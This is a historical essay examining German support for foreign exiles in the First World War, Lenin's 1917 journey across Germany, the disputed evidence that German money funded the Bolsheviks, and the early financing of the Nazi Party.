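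There is good evidence that some of Germany's partners had aims of their own. The Foreign Office's files on India include a letter from an Indian in Halle dated 11 August 1914, two months before Oppenheim's memorandum. Salih al-Sharif, a Tunisian scholar who wrote leaflets for German lines to drop on North African troops, had already persuaded the Ottoman officer Enver Pasha to declare a jihad against Italy in Libya in 1911, so he did not get the idea from Germany. The Persian exiles' journal *Kaveh*, which began in Berlin in 1916, continued for four years after the Kaiser's government fell.

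The exiles had their own aims, but Germany controlled the money, the passports and access to the prison camps. The Foreign Office also watched Asian and North African activists in Switzerland, so it evidently did not trust them all. One weakness of the partnership, according to Lüdke, was that nobody in Berlin seems to have asked why people who wanted to be rid of one colonial ruler should welcome another. The two sides shared little besides an enemy, which was enough to produce pamphlets and small expeditions.

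### The bet that seemed to pay

Germany had been funding some of the Bolsheviks' activities before they took power in Russia in November 1917. The following March, they signed a peace treaty that gave Germany control of a huge territory. Even that gain was brief, because the Soviet government cancelled the treaty two days after Germany signed the armistice in the west.

The fall of the Russian government after Germany sent money is less impressive when considered alongside the rest of the programme. If a sponsor backs ten unrelated ventures, each with a one in ten chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one will succeed. A single success is therefore roughly what to expect even if such money seldom works.

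Germany's ventures were related, however, and the dates suggest that their success depended on how weak the target state was. The ventures inside the Russian Empire produced little until the Tsar fell in March 1917. Within about a year, both the Bolsheviks and the Finnish Whites had won. Germany had been paying for subversion in Russia since early in the war, but by then the Russian state had weakened. British rule in India never came near such a collapse.

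The failures in Ireland, India and Afghanistan are weaker evidence that money was ineffective than they seem, because most of the promised help never arrived. They show that a sponsor without control of the sea or a safe land route has trouble delivering guns, but they don't show much about what the guns would have achieved. Russia was easier to reach, through neutral Sweden and across a long front, so money could get there. Whether it mattered depends on how much the Bolsheviks received and what they did with it.

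## What did Lenin gain from Germany's permission to cross its territory in 1917?

Lenin was living in Zurich when the Tsar fell in March 1917. In April the German government let him cross Germany by train with about thirty companions. Without its permission he would probably not have reached Russia before June. This support was in kind, and Germany had to provide little more than a carriage, an escort and some meals.

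### Why the exiles could not leave

An exile in Switzerland could go home through France and Britain and then by sea to Scandinavia, or north through Germany. German submarines made the sea crossing dangerous, and the Allies had little reason to help Russians who wanted their country to stop fighting. Some historians doubt that Britain would have stopped Lenin, but Senn's *New Documents on Lenin's Departure from Switzerland, 1917* cites British papers that suggest the risk was real. The Allied ministers in Stockholm discussed stopping him on his way through Sweden but dropped the idea because it might make matters worse.

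Lenin thought of wearing a wig, posing as a deaf and mute Swedish sailor, and hiring an aeroplane. In *Reminiscences of Lenin*, Krupskaya recalled warning him that he would dream of Mensheviks and give himself away by swearing in Russian.

Lenin saw early that Germany might let him through, and that asking would be dangerous. On 19 March he wrote to Inessa Armand, a fellow Bolshevik, wondering whether some Russian supporter of the war could raise the idea publicly. Grigory Zinoviev, his closest colleague, asked a Swiss socialist journalist to print a hint that Germany would benefit from letting the exiles pass, but the journalist refused.

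Martov, the Menshevik leader, proposed a solution at a meeting of exiles in Bern, also on 19 March. Germany would let them through in exchange for German and Austrian civilians interned in Russia. This would make the journey an official exchange between two governments, if the Russian government agreed.

### From Grimm to Platten

Robert Grimm, a leading Swiss socialist, took the plan to the Swiss foreign minister, Arthur Hoffmann, who privately approached Gisbert von Romberg, the German minister in Bern. By 28 March Grimm could tell the Russians that Berlin agreed in principle. The Germans were willing to let them travel first and arrange the exchange afterwards.

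Petrograd had not answered the exiles' telegrams. Most of their leaders wanted to keep trying, but Lenin did not. In his *Telegram to Robert Grimm* of 31 March, first published in 1924, he accepted the German offer on his party's behalf and said the party would organise the journey at once. He also circulated a statement that named Hoffmann. Grimm feared for Switzerland's neutrality and withdrew.

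The other parties' leaders met in Zurich on 2 April, and the minutes survive among Senn's documents. The Menshevik Pavel Axelrod warned that Lenin's step could discredit all of them. Martov said he trusted Lenin's motives, but the meeting adopted his resolution calling the decision a political error because nobody had yet shown that Russian consent was unobtainable. Only Anatoly Lunacharsky, a former Bolshevik, defended Lenin's decision. He passed on Lenin's view that people would condemn the exiles who stayed, not those who went.

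The next day Lenin recruited Fritz Platten, secretary of the Swiss Social Democratic Party, to finish the negotiations. Grimm objected that Platten would upset his plans, since another important matter was tied up with the journey. Karl Radek, a revolutionary from Austrian Poland who travelled with Lenin, later wrote in *Through Germany in the Sealed Coach* (1924) that Lenin wanted Grimm out of the way because he suspected him of wanting to broker a peace with Germany out of personal ambition. Romberg did urge Platten to work for peace while in Russia, but Platten replied that he would do so only on instructions from his party.

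Platten delivered nine conditions on 4 April. Germany was to admit exiles whatever their views on the war. It would treat their carriage as foreign territory, with no checks on passports or luggage, and nobody could enter without Platten's permission. In return, the travellers promised to campaign in Russia for the release of an equal number of internees. By Radek's account, Romberg remarked that he had supposed the Russians were asking him for a favour, not the other way round. Berlin accepted within three days. It could not enforce the promise about internees, so it was letting Lenin through because of what it expected him to do in Russia anyway.

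Lenin also wanted witnesses to the travel arrangements. In a letter of 4 April, first published in 1964, he mentioned a French newspaper report that Pavel Milyukov, the Russian foreign minister, was threatening to prosecute anyone who came through Germany. Lenin therefore thought French signatures on a record of the arrangements would be especially valuable. He hoped the novelist Romain Rolland would sign, but two French socialists signed instead.

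### How sealed was the train?

The group left Zurich on 9 April. The day after reaching Petrograd, Lenin (1917) reported to the city's Soviet, the council of workers' and soldiers' deputies that rivalled the Provisional Government. He counted 32 travellers, including 19 Bolsheviks, six members of the Bund and three supporters of a Paris anti-war newspaper. Other accounts give 30 or 33. The historian Schenk writes that nobody has settled the number or the full list of names.

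Schenk also calls the "sealed" train a myth. Platten, however, wrote that three of the carriage's doors had seals on them and that German officers guarded the fourth. Waller, in *Lenin och de tyska generalerna under första världskriget*, therefore accepts the word with some reservation. Inside, a chalk line on the floor divided the Russians from their escort. But Radek recalled that German soldiers at Frankfurt broke through a cordon with jugs of beer and asked when peace was coming.

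The travellers paid their own fares. Watt (1958) adds in *From the Finland Station* that they insisted on third class because they had little money. The Germans supplied food, including milk for the children, and Krupskaya remembered larger meals than the exiles were used to.

The carriage went from the Swiss border through Frankfurt and Berlin to Sassnitz, on the Baltic. The group took a ferry to Sweden on 12 April and stopped in Stockholm, where Lenin told the newspaper Politiken (1917) that every day counted. They then went north by rail, crossed into Finland by sleigh, and reached Petrograd at about 11 p.m. on 16 April. The Russian authorities refused to admit Platten and Radek.

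Németh (2010), in *Lenin hazautaztatása Oroszországba 1917 tavaszán*, reports that if the whole group had met the same refusal, the German army would have passed them through its own lines on the eastern front. The Kaiser suggested at breakfast that the travellers be given copies of the chancellor's speeches, but the general staff ignored him.

### Was there a secret deal?

German diplomatic files, which historians began publishing in the 1950s, suggest that the Foreign Ministry was behind Lenin's return to Russia. Writers had long blamed General Ludendorff, but his only direct part was to choose an escort when the diplomats asked for one. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign minister, wanted to strengthen the radical and peace-minded wing of Russian politics. The high command had no objection, provided the exiles travelled together under guard. One intelligence officer said his service had little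 interest in the scheme, and another officer passed on the general staff's fear that it would compromise everybody involved.

The most ambitious German plan came from Count Brockdorff-Rantzau, the minister in Copenhagen. On 2 April he urged Berlin to create the greatest possible chaos in Russia by backing the extremists, and predicted that the country would be near collapse in about three months. His plan fell short of proposing a Bolshevik government, which Waller thinks must have seemed improbable at the time.

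Stefan Possony, a biographer of Lenin, argued that Lenin and Germany had settled the journey by 2 April and that Platten's talks were a sham. His main evidence was a telegram with that date in which Lenin (1929) told his family in Petrograd when he would arrive. But Lenin sent it from Tornio, on the Finnish border, where the date followed the Russian calendar, thirteen days behind the Western one. He therefore sent it on 15 April by the Western calendar, when his journey was almost over.

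Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, caused similar confusion by telling the Kaiser that, as soon as the revolution broke out, he had ordered Romberg to offer the exiles passage. Watt and Németh both repeat this claim. Waller points out that nobody has found such an order from before 25 March, by which time Romberg had already reported the exiles' request. The chancellor was probably claiming credit for an idea that had come from Bern.

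Romberg's telegrams are better evidence. On 3 April he complained to Berlin that none of the revolutionaries had contacted him, evidently because they feared compromising themselves. He was writing to his own ministry and had no reason to pretend. Lenin's private letters fit this, since as late as 23 March he feared that neither England nor Germany would let him pass.

The one suspicious contact was between Georg Sklarz, an associate of Helphand, and the Bolshevik Mieczysław Bronski, who met in Zurich on 27 and 28 March. The woman who introduced them testified that Sklarz wanted to transport only anti-war socialists, and only men. Bronski demanded public permission for every exile. Sklarz also offered money. Lenin had helped open this channel by telling a follower in Copenhagen to correspond with Bronski about crossing Germany. But in his *Telegram to J. S. Hanecki* of 28 March, first published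 in 1930, he rejected the "Berlin variant" and said he would accept only a carriage obtained by the Swiss government or an official exchange. Grimm's better offer arrived the same day, though it is not clear whether the offer or the telegram came first.

The exiles investigated all this themselves. In September 1917 they appointed a commission with five voting members, including one Bolshevik, one Menshevik and two members of the Bund. It reported on 27 October, eleven days before the Bolsheviks took power. It found no secret agreement behind the trains, but left the Bronski talks unresolved because it could not question him. Senn concludes that the only fault it could find with Lenin's group was that they had broken ranks with the other exiles. The German files, which the commission never saw, largely support its findings.

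Németh also repeats claims that Lenin met Foreign Ministry officials during the stop in Berlin and settled financial questions with Helphand in Malmö. Either would change this account, but his only source for both is Elisabeth Heresch's biography of Nicholas II. Radek wrote that Helphand asked for a meeting in Stockholm and that Lenin refused and had colleagues make a formal record of the attempt. Radek was not a neutral witness, but the two claims still need better support.

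### The Mensheviks take the same route

Petrograd never approved the exchange, and the exiles who had called Lenin's decision an error later crossed Germany too. A second train left on 13 May and a third on 20 June, on essentially the same terms and under the same German consent of 28 March. According to Krupskaya, over two hundred people, including Martov, followed a month after Lenin. Schenk counts more than 400 passengers on all the trains, so the 19 Bolsheviks on the first made up less than 5% of the people Germany let through, although the later trains may have carried more Bolsheviks. *Russian Exiles En Route Home*, a news report of 19 April 1917, also mentions German permission for fifteen Socialist Revolutionaries.

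Germany did not reserve the route for Lenin's party, but its offer still favoured one side of Russian politics, because most of the exiles who needed it opposed the war. Socialists who supported the war could travel through Allied territory. One of them, Georgy Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, arrived that way three days before Lenin. Each alliance was helping the Russians whose views suited it. Lenin gained a head start of nearly five weeks over Martov through his own impatience, since the Germans had made the offer to both men.

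### How late would he have been?

If Germany had refused everybody, Lenin would have had to rely on the Allies. At the meeting of 2 April, Mark Natanson, a veteran Socialist Revolutionary, said a French deputy minister had told an acquaintance that the Allies would not obstruct the exiles, but that checking their identities would take so long that they could hardly return before June. This is second-hand, and the minister may have been putting them off. Leon Trotsky's case suggests that the estimate was reasonable, or even a little pessimistic. He sailed from New York in late March and reached Petrograd on 17 May, although the British held him in Canada for most of April. But Németh says that the Allies opened their route to exiles in response to Lenin's journey, so without the train it might have opened later.

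If Lenin had waited for Martov's train, he would have left Switzerland on 13 May and missed the weeks in which the Bolsheviks decided their policy. Lev Kamenev and Joseph Stalin had returned from Siberia in March and taken over *Pravda*, the party newspaper. They offered the Provisional Government conditional support, and the party was considering reunion with the Mensheviks. The day after he arrived in Petrograd, Lenin presented his April Theses, which rejected any support for the government and demanded an end to the war and a republic of soviets. The party's Petrograd committee voted against them by 13 to 2, but a national party conference adopted most of his programme between 7 and 12 May.

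Lenin could still have written from Zurich if he had stayed there, but his letters had not achieved much. He had sent *Pravda* four long articles, and the editors published only the first, with cuts.

This is the best argument that the train mattered more than any subsidy, because money could pay for more copies of *Pravda* but could not determine its content. In *Lenin's Journey*, Woodward goes further and argues that events would certainly have gone very differently without the trip.

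"Certainly" is too strong. *Letter from Afar, corrections from up close* (2017) argues that the editors used knowledge of Petrograd that Lenin lacked to improve his article without weakening its message, and that he too had to adjust when he arrived. If so, the party was already closer to his position than is usually claimed. The war also helped the party. The historian Nada Boškovska, interviewed by SonntagsZeitung (2017), describes a hungry population tired of fighting and a new government that continued the war. David Ryazanov, who did not yet belong to the party, told the meeting of 2 April, while Lenin was still in Switzerland, that the anti-war masses in Petrograd were following the Bolsheviks.

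The soldiers' mood could help only a party that clearly opposed both the war and the government. The Bolsheviks had not clearly taken that position in April, and merging with the Mensheviks would have made it harder to do so. Lenin's presence probably committed them to it sooner and more firmly. The effect of his April return on the seizure of power in November is harder to judge, because even if he had arrived in June, he would have had about five months to change the party's course. The German permission would look decisive if the Allies would otherwise have kept him out until the autumn.

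### The price of the ticket

Everyone involved had foreseen that the journey would cause political damage. Newspapers such as *Rech*, the organ of Milyukov's liberal party, soon suggested that the new arrivals served German interests. Lenin had prepared a defence in Stockholm, the communiqué *Russian Revolutionaries' Trip Across Germany* (1917), whose last paragraph listed the foreign socialists who had endorsed the journey. *Rech* and another Petrograd paper printed it on 18 April without that paragraph. Lenin complained that no "bourgeois" newspaper would reprint his report to the Soviet.

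The conditions Lenin had imposed on Romberg could not change the fact that an enemy government had let him through because it expected to benefit. When the Provisional Government accused him of treason in July, the journey was the only part of its case that he had never denied.

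## Did German money pay for the Bolsheviks' growth in 1917?

German officials set money aside to support the Bolsheviks in 1917 and claimed credit when the party grew. But historians have firmly documented only one payment that reached the party before it seized power, and it was spent on a conference in Stockholm. Most of the argument is about what other German payments, if any, reached the party.

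### Helphand's plan

Helphand, or Parvus, had been a serious revolutionary. The early Marxist newspaper *Iskra* was printed in his Munich flat, and in 1905 he and Trotsky led the St Petersburg Soviet. He also badly wanted to be rich. Gorky let him collect the German royalties on a play, most of which were meant for the Russian party. Gorky recalled that Helphand spent about 100,000 marks of this money touring Italy with a young woman. By 1914 he was in Turkey, where he made good money supplying food to the army.

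On 7 January 1915 Alexander Parvus told a German ambassador that the German government and the Russian revolutionaries wanted the same thing. Berlin invited him within three days. *Alexander Parvus, Financier of World Revolution* (Khavkin, 2008) recounts that in early March he gave the Foreign Ministry a 23-page memorandum on how to overthrow the Tsar and break up the empire. In the first item of his draft, he proposed that Germany give the Bolsheviks money and contact their leaders in Switzerland. Other items covered blowing up Siberian railway bridges, simple recipes for explosives, and barricades in the capital.

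The Treasury approved two million marks for revolutionary propaganda in Russia, and Helphand received half at once. At the end of December 1915 he also signed for one million roubles. He had told the German minister in Copenhagen that 20 million roubles would pay for a revolution and that it would start on 22 January 1916, but only strikes took place that day.

Probably not much of this money went to Lenin. Helphand had visited him in Bern in May 1915, but the two failed to agree. *The Bolsheviks' "German Gold" Revisited* (Lyandres, 1995) describes a network of 18 agents whom Helphand ran from Copenhagen. They apparently gave money to various revolutionary groups, but no agent was known to be a Bolshevik or to have carried German money to the party.

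### A trading company full of Bolsheviks

Helphand's business had much closer ties to Lenin than Helphand's agents did. In the summer of 1915 he founded the Trading and Export Company in Copenhagen and made Jakub Fürstenberg its managing director. Fürstenberg, a Polish socialist also known as Hanecki, was one of Lenin's most trusted helpers. The company's legal adviser was Mieczysław Kozlowski, a Bolshevik lawyer in Petrograd.

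The company supplied Russia with goods that the war had made scarce, such as medicines, thermometers and contraceptives. Many came from Germany, an enemy country, so dealers passed them through several Scandinavian firms to hide their origin in the paperwork. One of the company's main agents in Petrograd was Samuil Zaks, the brother-in-law of Lenin's colleague Zinoviev. Zaks had earlier managed the money of every Bolshevik publication in the city. In 1916 the businesswoman Evgeniia Sumenson took over much of the selling, banking the proceeds and sending payment to Scandinavia.

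German officials helped the company. Georg Sklarz, who put up half its capital from April 1916, also collected economic intelligence for the German General Staff. Lyandres finds little evidence that the staff paid him, but it did help him get permits for his goods. The permits may have been worth more to him than a salary, because he was smuggling medicine into a country short of it.

Historians disagree about where the company's first capital came from. Khavkin describes Helphand building a commercial empire after moving the German million to Copenhagen, while Lyandres says he invested money he had made in Turkey. Both accounts could be partly right, since Helphand did not keep public and private funds carefully apart.

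In January 1917 the Danish police arrested Fürstenberg for exporting medical goods without a licence. He paid a small fine, had to leave the country and moved to Stockholm. In April Lenin appointed him, Radek and another of the company's managers, Wacław Worowski, to run the party's Foreign Bureau there. From then on, the same men sent telegrams to Petrograd about both party affairs and shipments.

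### The July accusation

French intelligence intercepted some of the telegrams and passed them to the Provisional Government. The cabinet looked at them on 7 July, and most ministers thought them too weak to support a charge. On the evening of 17 July, as armed soldiers and workers on the streets of Petrograd demanded that the soviets take power, the justice minister, Pavel Pereverzev, acting without his colleagues, released a summary to the press. Historians usually explain this as a desperate attempt to save the government, but Lyandres argues that Pereverzev had been preparing the release for weeks and had already arranged for a former Bolshevik, Grigorii Aleksinskii, to put his name to the story.

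A small pro-war socialist newspaper printed the story the next morning under the headline "Lenin, Hanecki & Co. Spies". The story rested on the telegrams, which the article barely described, and on the testimony of Dmitrii Ermolenko, a junior officer and former prisoner of war. Ermolenko said German intelligence officers had told him that Lenin was working for them. This was hearsay from the enemy, and researchers later identified Ermolenko as a trained German agent.

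The authorities arrested Sumenson, Kozlowski and several party leaders, while Lenin and Zinoviev hid in Finland. On 3 August a special commission charged Lenin and others with treason. The Bolshevik seizure of power stopped the trial, which had been due to open within days. The commission's papers then stayed closed for 74 years.

The Bolsheviks' response to the affair made them look as if they had something to hide. Lenin and Zinoviev denied any contact with Helphand, although the party's representative in Stockholm worked for him. In a private letter, Lenin asked Fürstenberg to publish every telegram with an explanation, but Fürstenberg never did.

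### Sixty-six telegrams

For decades Western historians relied on 29 telegrams that Boris Nikitin, the head of Petrograd counter-intelligence, printed in his memoirs in the 1930s. Nikitin had taken them from notes made in 1917, without dates or numbers and with many names misspelt. He had never led the main investigation. Lyandres found the set that the government had used, 66 telegrams from the Petrograd telegraph office, among the papers of a Russian military attaché. He printed all of them, with a commentary on each.

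Counter-intelligence officers pulled any telegram that mentioned a suspect by name, and Fürstenberg had sent or received 47 of the 66. The method was so crude that a larger batch of 120 included a message from Ilya Trotskii, a newspaper correspondent who had nothing to do with the revolutionary Leon Trotsky, and the letters of a consular employee and his mother who shared a surname with a well-known socialist.

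Lyandres found no sign in the telegrams of money going from Stockholm to Petrograd. Goods went to Petrograd and payments for them came back, at times as much as 100,000 roubles. In the first telegram, Fürstenberg complains to Sumenson that he has heard nothing for over a month and needs money urgently, which is an odd request if he was supposed to be sending Sumenson money for the revolution.

He also found no code in the messages. "Nestle sends no flour" matched a real trade. Helphand's company was an agent for Nestlé, which exported flour to Russia, and Sumenson was responsible for receiving it. Several historians had read the message as a request for German cash. When Fürstenberg and Radek asked whether to send telegrams to *Pravda* and "what should be their size", they wanted to know how many words the paper would take, because they wrote for it. Investigators thought they were discussing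 the size of a subsidy.

The commission's own files, which became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, support the same conclusion. Its investigators examined Sumenson's accounts and every foreign payment into Russia from late 1914 to July 1917, and concluded that her dealings were purely commercial. Their failure to find a subsidy is substantial evidence against one, because they were working for a government that badly wanted to convict Lenin.

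But a sponsor can also deliver a subsidy as goods. If Sumenson sold medicines for 1,000 roubles, sent 800 to Stockholm and gave 200 to the party, no money would have entered Russia, and every telegram would look the same. Some historians have argued that the party relied on the company's profits. Ruling this out requires knowing where the money from the sales went.

Lyandres reports that the investigators found Kozlowski, supposedly the party's main link to the money, had received a total of 23,424 roubles in legal fees during 1916 and 1917. The company was also doing poorly by the spring of 1917, because payments were slow and the rouble was falling. It may have put some money into party funds, but it was too weak financially to fund a national movement.

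Lyandres argues that the German money did not travel by the route the Provisional Government described, but he does not clear the party altogether. He accepts that the German Foreign Ministry allocated substantial sums to support Bolshevik anti-war work in 1917, and the telegrams show that men close to Lenin had regular dealings with German agents.

### Moor's money

The only payment Lyandres could document came through Karl Moor, a Swiss socialist who had been an agent of the Austrian and then the German government. In the summer of 1917, Moor offered financial help to the Foreign Bureau in Stockholm. According to the published minutes of the party's Central Committee, the leaders turned him down because they could not check where the money came from.

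But party records opened in the 1990s show that the Foreign Bureau had taken a contribution from Moor then worth 230,000 marks, or about 670,000 of today's euros. The bureau spent the money on a September conference of anti-war socialists in Stockholm, whose delegates included Germans, and none of it reached the party in Petrograd.

The sum was less than 1% of the roughly 40 million marks Germany had allocated for Russia by January 1918. But if the Central Committee could record a refusal while its own bureau spent the money, the absence of other gifts from the official minutes doesn't prove that there were none.

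### Kühlmann's boast

The best evidence for a larger subsidy comes from Richard von Kühlmann, the German foreign minister. On 29 September 1917, more than a month before the Bolsheviks seized power, he wrote to the army's high command that their movement "could never have attained the scale or the influence" it had without continual German support. *Shock for Imperialists* (Pearce, 1958) quotes the passage from Zeman's edition of the captured German files.

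On 3 December Kühlmann went further in a message meant for the Kaiser, writing that only "a steady flow of funds through various channels and under varying labels" had allowed the Bolsheviks to build up *Pravda*, conduct energetic propaganda and widen their narrow base. The historian George Katkov published the message in 1956, and The Spectator (1956) printed the central passage.

Kühlmann's message is hard to dismiss because he was writing in secret to people on his own side and named the newspaper that the money had supposedly built. If the money moved through different channels and under different labels, as he wrote, that would also explain why investigators who followed a single trading company found nothing. The Spectator's columnist assumed that a minister would tell his sovereign the truth and called the message the first documentary proof that the party had taken German money before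 it took power. He added that Lenin might not have known whose money it was, or might have preferred not to ask.

But Kühlmann was reporting to his emperor on a policy that had just succeeded, so he had every reason to claim that the policy caused the success. The chancellor had made a similar claim about Lenin's journey. Kühlmann had also been in office only since August 1917, so he depended on his officials for information about *Pravda*'s growth in the spring, and they depended on agents who were paid to produce results. His message gives no amounts, dates or names of recipients, and no matching receipt from the party has turned up.

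The Germans gave the Bolsheviks some help in kind. Pearce, writing in a British Trotskyist journal and sympathetic to the Bolsheviks, concedes that it was considerable. German agents in Stockholm bought large quantities of Bolshevik publications to distribute at the front, and had a pamphlet by Nikolai Bukharin reprinted on rice paper and smuggled into Russia. Bulk purchases of this kind subsidise a party while looking like ordinary sales. They may be part of what Kühlmann meant by "varying labels", and they would have let the party's leaders say that they had never taken German money.

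Richard Pipes, in his 1990 history of the revolution, treated the July accusation as broadly true. He wrote that Germany distributed its subsidies through Helphand's company, with the telegrams as cover. Lyandres objects that Pipes relied almost entirely on Nikitin's memoirs here. The objection weakens Pipes's account of how the money moved, but not Kühlmann's statements, which Nikitin had never seen. Khavkin, writing after Lyandres, still thinks the revolution would probably not have happened as it did without Helphand and German money.

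### The 750,000 roubles

Sean McMeekin revived the case in *The Russian Revolution* (2017). The Herald's review quotes his judgement that an "out of touch" Lenin would have had little impact without German funds to propagandise the army. McMeekin's evidence includes Nikitin's report that Sumenson confessed to passing money to Kozlowski. It also includes a claim by Alexander Kerensky, who headed the Provisional Government from July, that he had seen documents showing a withdrawal of 750,000 roubles from her account at the Siberian Bank.

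A withdrawal that large needs explaining, but by itself it shows only that money left the account of a woman whose job was to collect payment for imported goods and send it on. Sumenson had suppliers to pay, and she was trying to get funds out of Russia before the authorities stopped her. In one telegram she reported that a bank had returned a deposit of 100,000 roubles, apparently because the government had just banned transfers abroad. She could have been telling the truth in her confession about paying Kozlowski, since the investigators also found those payments, which came to about 3% of 750,000 roubles.

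The fiercest reply to McMeekin came from David North, a leading Trotskyist. *Professor Sean McMeekin and the construction of a historical lie (Part II)* (North, 2017), published on the World Socialist Web Site, calls McMeekin's book anti-communist propaganda and McMeekin a falsifier. Most of that is abuse, but North identifies a real error. McMeekin cites Lyandres as saying that these matters had to remain obscure for lack of evidence from Russian archives, but Lyandres had used those archives and concluded that the July charges were unfounded.

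North quotes a more respectable source on this point, Rex Wade, a historian of 1917. Wade praised Lyandres for claiming only what his documents showed, which was that no German money came by Helphand's supposed route that year. North is less careful, writing that Lyandres's work "demolishes" the official case but leaving out that Lyandres thought German aid had probably reached the party through other intermediaries.

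Lyandres told North's website in 2017 that he had seen nothing new to change his conclusions. Russian historians have since shown more interest in other questions. In Tauber and Tschubarjan's *Zeitenwende* (2022), a volume from a joint German-Russian commission, Vladimir Buldakov describes historians' growing interest in rumour, everyday life and what ordinary people believed. The dispute still rests mainly on the German files captured in 1945 and the Russian files opened after 1991.

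### Could the party have paid for *Pravda* itself?

The Bolshevik press grew very fast. By the summer of 1917 the party had about forty newspapers, which together printed some 320,000 copies a day. It had also bought its own printing plant in Petrograd for about 250,000 roubles. The dispute is over whose money the party used to buy the plant, although the Herald's reviewer states that the Germans supplied Lenin with a press.

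Some of the Bolsheviks' money came from *Pravda*'s readers. In April the paper appealed for 75,000 roubles to buy a press, and it printed long lists of donations from factories and regiments. This first appeal would have covered 30% of the price, and others followed. Party members also paid dues, and by the Bolsheviks' own generous count, membership rose from about 24,000 early in the year to 240,000 by August.

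Sales would have brought in more. If readers had paid five kopecks for each of those 320,000 copies, the papers would have taken 16,000 roubles a day, and the plant would have cost about sixteen days' takings. The real income was lower, because the party gave many copies away at the front, and most of it went on paper, wages and distribution. A mass party with a popular newspaper could therefore have afforded the press. Keeping dozens of papers going at a loss would have been harder, and an outside subsidy would have been most useful for that. Without the papers' accounts, nobody can say how large the losses were.

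The Bolsheviks' recovery after July is rough evidence that they did not depend on money from Helphand's company. That month, troops wrecked *Pravda*'s office and the new printing plant, and the government closed the paper. Sumenson was in jail, Fürstenberg could not safely enter Russia, and newspaper readers across the country had heard the charge that Lenin was a German spy. Yet the party brought its newspaper back under a series of new names, and in September it won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets.

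The main change in between was that General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander, sent troops towards Petrograd. The government needed the left's help against him and released several of the Bolsheviks it had arrested, and the party looked like the defender of the revolution. The test doesn't rule out German money continuing to arrive by other routes, but it makes it unlikely that the party depended on the channel at the centre of the July accusation to survive.

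### Allied money

The Bolsheviks' opponents had foreign sponsors too. Albert Thomas, a French socialist and cabinet minister who visited Russia that spring, set up a publishing house in Petrograd to produce pro-war propaganda. Evgenii Semenov, the head of its editorial board, helped persuade the newspaper to print the accusation that Lenin was living on foreign money. Semenov later gave an American official the forged Sisson papers, which purported to prove the same thing.

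American money arrived in larger amounts. William Boyce Thompson, a copper magnate who led the American Red Cross mission to Russia, gave a million dollars of his own that autumn to a committee of moderate socialists who wanted to keep Russia in the war. At the year's average exchange rate, his gift was about 25 times Moor's. The committee spent Thompson's money on newspapers, pamphlets and speakers. British intelligence also sent the novelist Somerset Maugham to Petrograd with British and American funds to support the same side.

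The Provisional Government could borrow far larger sums. The United States opened credits of $325 million for it during 1917, though these were for war supplies, not party politics.

The German total for the Bolsheviks is unknown, so nobody can work out which side had more to spend on propaganda. The pro-war socialists clearly had wealthy backers, but this did them little good. Thompson's committee was asking exhausted soldiers to go on fighting. The Bolsheviks were offering peace, and the peasants among those soldiers could also expect land, so a rouble spent on the Bolshevik message probably won much more support.

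Kühlmann's statements make some German subsidy likely, and it could have been a large part of the party's income in the spring, when membership was small. The money may well have helped the party print more newspapers and reach the front sooner than it could have on its own. It is much less likely to explain the party's popularity in the autumn.

### After the seizure of power

German records are much fuller for the period after the Bolsheviks took power. On 9 November 1917, two days after they overthrew the Provisional Government, the German Treasury approved 15 million marks for political propaganda in Russia. By the following January, Germany had allocated a total of 40 million marks for Russia. If that total includes the 15 million, Germany had set aside at most 25 million marks for all the parties and national movements it backed there in the preceding three-plus years of war.

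The payments continued after the peace treaty of March 1918. In May Kühlmann told Count Mirbach, the new ambassador in Moscow, to spend larger sums because it was in Germany's interest that the Bolsheviks survive. Mirbach replied in early June that he needed three million marks a month to compete with the Allies. That month the Treasury agreed to a new fund of 40 million marks.

These documents give amounts, dates and a stated purpose, so they are far more specific than anything from before November 1917, but they are mostly evidence of what officials approved. Before his assassination on 6 July 1918, Mirbach doubted that the Bolsheviks would last and was also looking for a friendly government to replace them, so some of the money may have gone to their rivals.

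The 1918 money came after Lenin had taken power, when he already controlled a state bank and a gold reserve. Popular accounts often count it among the funds that helped him take power, which makes the subsidy look larger and better proven than it was. In August 1918 his government agreed to pay Germany six billion marks in compensation, 150 times the fund the German Treasury had approved in June, and in September it sent the first trainloads of gold to Berlin.

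## Who paid for the Nazi Party before Hitler became chancellor?

No one has found a foreign government that sponsored the Nazi Party as Germany sponsored revolutionaries in Russia. Most of the party's alleged secret backers were German, first army officers in Munich and then coal and steel magnates in the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region. The army did help early enough to matter. Some magnates also gave money, but the pre-1933 payments that historians have traced were a small part of what the party spent. Members and paying audiences probably covered much more.

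### Army money and Munich patrons, 1919–23

Hitler was on the army's payroll when he attended his first meeting of the German Workers' Party in September 1919. Captain Karl Mayr, who ran the army's political propaganda in Munich, had sent him to observe it. Hitler joined the party but drew army pay until the end of March 1920, so the state supported the party's best speaker for about six months.

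In December 1920 the party bought a failing Munich newspaper, the *Völkischer Beobachter*, for 120,000 marks plus its debts. A loan from army funds under General Franz von Epp covered half the price, and the nationalist writer Dietrich Eckart pledged his property as security. At 1921 prices the army's half was worth about 30,000 of today's euros, but a party with two or three thousand members would have struggled to raise it.

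The private patrons who followed included the publisher Hugo Bruckmann and the piano manufacturer Edwin Bechstein, according to a 1985 article in The New York Review of Books. They seem to have given mostly to please their wives, who both admired Hitler, but their help was crucial at a difficult moment. Raico (1985), in *Big Business*, adds the Pan-German League, a nationalist pressure group, and Russian émigrés who had fled the Bolsheviks. The Berlin engineering magnate Ernst von Borsig tried to raise money for Hitler in 1922 but got little from his colleagues.

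Foreign currency was especially useful in 1923, when the mark was losing value every day. Ernst Hanfstaengl, a Harvard graduate from a family of Munich art publishers, lent $1,000 that helped turn the party's newspaper into a daily. Hitler reportedly brought 33,000 Swiss francs back from a trip to Zurich. Both sums came from private sympathisers. The better-known story that American bankers funded Hitler, published in 1933 under the name Sidney Warburg, is a hoax.

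The Bavarian authorities' leniency probably helped Hitler more than any of these gifts. In April 1924 a Munich court convicted him of high treason for his failed putsch of the previous November. It declined to deport him, although he was an Austrian citizen, and gave him the minimum sentence of five years, but he was released before Christmas.

### The accounts of a Munich branch, 1925–29

Prison and a ban on the party had cut Hitler off from his early donors, and the party he refounded in February 1925 was poor. *Die Finanzierung der Parteiarbeit*, a study of the Munich party's finances, reconstructs how the party's neighbourhood sections supported themselves. The best records come from Schwabing, the section with the most members.

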